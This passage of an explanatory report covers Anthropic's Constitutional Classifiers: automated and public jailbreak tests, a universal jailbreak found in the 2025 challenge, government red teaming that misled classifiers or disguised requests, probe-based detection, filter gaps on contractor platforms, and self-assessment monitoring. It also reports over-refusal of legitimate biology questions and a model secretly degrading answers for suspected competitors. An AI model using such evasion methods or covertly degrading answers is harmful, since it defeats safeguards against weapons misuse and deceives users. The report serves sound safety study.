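For the next test, Sharma and colleagues used the published constitution to build classifiers for chemical weapons alone. The classifiers guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, as it was before any safety training. Safety training had made the classifiers worse, probably because it teaches a model a broader idea of harm than the constitution's.

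This time, software generated the attacks by combining published jailbreaks, new ones from internal red teaming and various text transformations. All of them targeted ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers discarded prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model. They also set aside 5,681 attacks that used methods absent from the classifiers' training data. An attack now counted as successful if the answer covered at least two points and at least a quarter of what a helpful-only model's answer typically covered, and if it passed a final check by a language model.

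The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to below 5 percent, or 4.4 percent according to Anthropic's summary. No single prompt transformation got answers to all ten questions. The trained classifiers also beat three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the researchers had only instructed to act as classifiers, and they cost less to run. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of augmentation generally improved the results.

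The researchers checked separately whether the output classifier stopped answers soon enough. They took 10,000 attacks and cut off each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17 percent, the part already visible to the user was harmful.

The classifiers raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The effect was larger in 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry, where Claude itself refused 3.6 percent and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. They wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, a test written for specialists. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

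The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Nearly all of the added cost comes from processing users' input, since the average exchange in the researchers' sample contained about 19,300 input tokens and only 600 output tokens.

These figures probably overstate the system's robustness a little. The researchers chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within fixed limits on false positives. More importantly, as in the rapid repair experiment, the attacks did not adapt to the defence, so a low success rate does not rule out somebody finding an attack that works every time.

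### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the new classifiers, and somebody found a universal jailbreak within that week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 13,960 people tried it, sending more than 800,000 messages over an estimated 10,000 hours or more. Its main figures cover only the 339 people who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

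For the first five days nobody passed all eight levels. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, announced on 9 February that someone had done so, but without a universal jailbreak, as The Decoder (2025) reported. By the end, four participants or teams had passed every level:

| Winner | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova | Universal jailbreak |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Borderline universal |
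| Valen Tagliabue (first to pass all eight) | Not universal |
| Andres Aldana | Not universal |

Anthropic called Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline because it needed considerable changes for some questions and parts of the answer as input for the last question. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that a "bug bounty program" had found one universal jailbreak. It almost certainly meant the public challenge, since the earlier bounty on HackerOne found none.

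Anthropic launched the challenge without prizes, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a user who objected that the community was doing unpaid work to increase the profits of a company with closed models. On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms that Anthropic decided to reward two more participants as well, bringing the total to $55,000 for four winners. Anthropic does not seem to have answered the critic directly, but the prizes addressed at least part of the complaint.

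People also complained about how Anthropic ran the challenge. On the first day, VentureBeat reported a bug in the interface that let some people advance without jailbreaking anything. One of them was Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker. Pliny later declined to compete for the prizes and complained of bugs, faulty judging and shifting goals, according to the notes for *Jailbreaking AGI*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. Pliny also wanted Anthropic to release the data.

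Anthropic's review supports the complaint about judging, although the effect was small. The automatic grader had refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and 10 percent of those on the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26 percent of all submissions. It also regraded the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. It did not address the demand for open data in its account of the results.

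Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live product it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

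Both points are fair, but other features of the challenge made it a weaker test. It lasted only a week, and the prizes came to about $15 for each hour the 339 main participants spent. Most of them won nothing. Someone who badly wanted a weapon might have worked harder, and so might professionals if the prizes had matched what they could earn elsewhere.

The prototype had withstood a similar number of hours of attack without yielding a universal jailbreak, while the less strict system yielded one. The comparison is rough because the questions, grading and participants all differed, but it suggests that some of the prototype's strength came from refusing so much. Sharma had told MIT Technology Review at the launch that the system was not "bulletproof" and that what mattered was how much effort a jailbreak took, since enough effort would deter many people. By that standard the classifiers did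 fairly well, but the effort of finding a jailbreak doesn't deter people who get a working one from someone else.

### What partial answers are worth in a long project

Sharma and colleagues used the bounty results to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a novice in a long project. If the steps are independent and the novice has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, the chance of getting all ten answers in a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent.

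The researchers' own model is more generous to the attacker, because a vague answer may sometimes be enough. It gives a step a 95 percent chance of success with a fully detailed answer, 50 percent with half the detail and 5 percent with less. The most successful participant had answered six of the ten questions in full detail, so the model assumes a 60 percent chance of a full answer and a 40 percent chance of a partial one. Each step then succeeds with probability

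0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

compared with 0.95 for an unguarded model. The difference looks modest for one step but grows quickly:

| Steps | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8-fold |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps. This is higher than the figure in the table, probably because they simulated individual projects, and a few lucky projects raise the average well above the median.

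They warn that the model is illustrative, not a precise estimate. Real steps differ in difficulty, the three success rates are rough guesses, and real attackers may have different skills and resources from the participants. However, the 60 percent comes from the best of more than a hundred people, who also received feedback that a real attacker would lack.

The assumption of independence matters most. A novice whose first attempt fails can ask again, which makes long projects easier than in the model. Attackers who succeed at one step also tend to succeed at others, because the same jailbreak may work on many questions. In the extreme case, 60 percent of attackers have a jailbreak that works at every step and the rest have none. The average chance of a detailed answer is still 60 percent per step, but the chance of getting all ten rises from 0.6 percent to 60 percent, and would be the same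 for a project of any length. Correlation can also help the defender, since one essential question that no jailbreak can get answered may end the project.

The public challenge came close to that extreme case. Ismailov and Asanova used one strategy to get detailed answers to all eight questions. An attacker who had that strategy would succeed at each step about as often as against an unguarded model, where the success rate is 95 percent, and the reductions in the table would disappear until Anthropic noticed and blocked the jailbreak.

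## Constitutional Classifiers in Anthropic's products

Anthropic first used Constitutional Classifiers on a public model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 rules concern all CBRN weapons, but the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The Safeguards organisation ran the classifiers on live traffic.

### The protections on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy required protections robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely routes to a weapon, not blocking every conceivable route. Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on defending against universal jailbreaks that leave most of the model's ability intact, and accepted weaker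 protection against people who need only a little help.

The company also ran slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations and paid vendors to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The four winners of the public challenge had needed about 50 hours on average, so at that pace the top reward would be about $520 an hour. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from the blocking classifiers.

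In automated tests before the release, the classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts based on 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3 percent of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1 percent for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. As in the earlier automated tests, though, the attacks did not adapt to the classifiers. Anthropic warned that the classifiers on its products might be easier to break than those in the public challenge because they were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms.

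Anthropic forecast in the document that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It gave reasons but no calculation. It also said that adjusting the classifiers to stop a new attack would often take one to ten days. If each repair took five days, the forecast would allow one new public jailbreak every 25 to 50 days. The forecast doesn't cover secret jailbreaks, which Anthropic considered less likely to reach someone building a weapon.

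Anthropic had some evidence that repairs would work. It split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date and trained a classifier on generated variations of the earlier half. The new classifier took less than an hour to build and cut the success rate of the later half from 11 to 0.53 percent. However, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, so frequent repairs could gradually make the system worse for biologists.

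Anthropic later judged that the ASL-3 standard was feasible, and noted that some other companies had introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. This fits the argument that safeguards at one company encourage others to adopt similar ones, though the other companies may have had their own reasons.

### Testing by the British and American governments

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked several versions of the classifiers before and after release. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that some attacks used false statements in the text to mislead a classifier, and others disguised the request or the answer. The testers also built software that gradually improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one.

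One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that single attack would not have stopped similar ones. The company did not describe the new structure, but it was probably the one Cunningham and colleagues presented in January 2026, since their system addresses the same kind of weakness and they thank both institutes for red teaming.

The testers had much more help than an ordinary attacker. Anthropic gave them unguarded models, details of the architecture, lists of known weaknesses and live classifier scores. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what a novice could do, but it shows that the bounties had left serious weaknesses undiscovered. Outside researchers have broken other layered safeguards. For example, in its 2025 study STACK, the nonprofit FAR.AI defeated a set of classifiers it had assembled itself.

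### Judging answers together with their questions

The original output classifier checked Claude's responses without the user's question, so attackers could get past it by having Claude write responses that looked harmless on their own. Other attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer text to get past the input classifier.

Such tricks often make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent, respectively. Guessing would score about 25 percent. The large gap between the two results worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

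Their solution was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the question and then checks the answer alongside it as Claude writes. They found that the existing input classifier could do this without special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the safeguards cost 50 percent more to run.

To reduce the computation required, the researchers added a smaller classifier in front. It checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious, about 10 percent of traffic, to the larger one. A false alarm at this stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user, so the small classifier can be oversensitive. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

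Jerry Wei led this part of the work with help from Alwin Peng and others, and Giulio Zhou did the red teaming with one other person. All three were founding members of the Safeguards Research Team. Sharma wrote most of the paper. Many of the other authors worked on infrastructure and monitoring, so people outside the research team also helped build the finished system.

### A detector inside the model

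The final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As Claude processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total z into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that Claude has to compute anyway. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

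A single word, such as the name of a toxin, can briefly raise the score, so the researchers averaged z over 16 tokens during training. Conversations that start innocently and turn harmful posed another problem, because the training label applies to the whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50 percent for the shared beginning.

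The researchers therefore gave each position in the text a weight proportional to e^z̄, where z̄ is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training this way barely penalizes the probe for low scores before the harm begins, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. In their tests, this worked better than the first classifiers' method, which trained on the highest score so far.

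By itself, the probe let through about 1.4 percent of attacks in a collection of old jailbreaks. That nearly matched the larger classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two worked best because they tended to make different mistakes. In the finished system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier, and the final score is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

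Anthropic also argued that the model's internal activity would be much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers. This is plausible, but the probe tests used attacks developed against other systems.

For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live product. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges, which would have ended in refusals.

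### How much the new system improved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to at least six of eight CBRN questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
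| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The new system is about 29 times cheaper than the previous one. The researchers emphasise a 40-fold reduction, but that is relative to the exchange classifier, an intermediate design. Anthropic estimated that the new system would add only about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

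The improvement in refusals is much smaller than the 87 percent drop Anthropic reported, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The 0.38 percent is the statistically insignificant increase reported in the 2025 paper. Compared with the 0.073 percent in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused even less. The models and periods differed, so small differences between these rates may mean little. Anthropic also described the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, although the paper counts all flagged traffic. If some of those 500 exchanges were harmful, the rate of mistaken refusals was below 0.05 percent.

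The final system's results alone are weak evidence that it is more robust than the previous system. If both were equally easy to break, the final system would have one or none of their 14 serious weaknesses about 15 percent of the time by chance, given its share of the attempts. The three newer designs together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous system. A gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance only about 4 or 5 percent of the time, so judging answers in context probably helped.

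Even this calculation assumes that the rounds were comparable. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions. It also gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics. The better information and higher top reward should have produced stronger attacks, but the lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged people from submitting weaker ones, so the net effect is hard to guess.

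Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers++ in an estimated 1,736 hours. They also found none for the two-stage system, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore poor evidence that none exists.

### Blocked questions about biology

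At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, most users never notice the classifiers. Anthropic accepted far more disruption with Claude Fable 5, a stronger model it released in 2026. It judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier blocked a question, a less capable Claude model answered it instead.

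Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had known the original safeguards would frustrate legitimate users, but argued that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. For the August update, it rewrote the classifier's constitution with outside experts to exempt more harmless uses, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent, mainly by allowing questions about health, symptoms and education.

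Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company promised access for trusted researchers, and its Life Sciences Verification Program offers verified professionals looser safeguards on Claude's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Verifying users is probably the only workable approach, since a technical question alone may not reveal its purpose.

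Users also objected to a Fable 5 safeguard unrelated to weapons. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the model secretly gave worse answers to people suspected of building competing AI models, whereas the biology and cybersecurity safeguards notified users when switching them to another model. After the complaints, Anthropic agreed to make this safeguard visible too, which meant accepting more false positives. Visible blocks help innocent users understand what went wrong, but they also let attackers see which attempts failed.

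### Eleven months without classifiers for contractors

From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Claude's answers. Anthropic disclosed this in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations.

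Anthropic had left its vendors to vet contractors, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even fairly basic attackers. The company admitted that someone planning misuse could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. In its 2025 safeguards document, it had promised to check that protections worked consistently across its products, and had discussed attackers who exploit exemptions for trusted customers. Its first risk report, in February 2026, did not cover the contractor platforms.

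Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either good or bad purposes.

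Anthropic concluded the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That seems reasonable, although the review could have missed anything disguised well enough to fool Claude Sonnet 5. Staff also sampled only a few of the red-teaming transcripts, where misuse would have been easiest to hide. The company said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely, and it raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

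In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

Neither incident involved a clever jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that software bugs could defeat even a perfect classifier, and recommended testing the system end to end. A malicious contractor would have found it far easier to take a job than to spend the dozens of hours that a universal jailbreak usually required.

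### Automated attackers

Anthropic set a goal of developing, by January 2027, a red-teaming method that outperformed the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. It wanted to prepare for attackers such as state-sponsored teams, since a bounty cannot reproduce their skill and persistence.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had succeeded. It had run the automated system against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions as in bounties held between April and September. Across the 24 combinations of question and classifier, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

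Anthropic can now test a new classifier thoroughly within days and use the successful attacks to improve it. The result also makes the hours people spend in a bounty a less useful measure of security, because a capable attacker could automate the search too. The announcement does not report how much dangerous detail either the system or the people obtained, or whether any single attack worked on all eight questions. Anthropic plans to publish more.

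### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Blocking classifiers cover a few dangerous subjects, but people also misuse Claude for fraud, hacking and many other things. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced an Anthropic method that uses little compute to look for all of these. After each answer, the system gives Claude a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request seems harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused and how urgently a person should review it.

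The work appeared on the wider Safeguards organisation's blog, but its last author, Erik Jones, is a founding member of the research team. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026.

The assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. The increase is less than 2 percent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026). To train Claude to make these assessments, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, write examples based on the safety rules, and then rewarded Claude for accurate assessments in simulated conversations. Larger models did much better. At the same false positive rate, the smallest of four caught about 16 percent of violations and the largest 96 percent.

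On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78 percent of potentially harmful conversations and 94 percent of high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with a stronger classifier, since nobody knew the true number of harmful conversations. Misuse that both models overlook does not appear in the results.

At that rate, most flags would be false. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety team. When the researchers used self-assessment to block attacks directly, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79 to 54 percent, because they could see what triggered a block and try something else.

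Running it silently avoids that problem, although the news site described the practice in its headline as secret surveillance of users. Anthropic has used it to find large-scale misuse that its other methods missed. One business customer had sent more than 100,000 requests involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it also led the company to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams.
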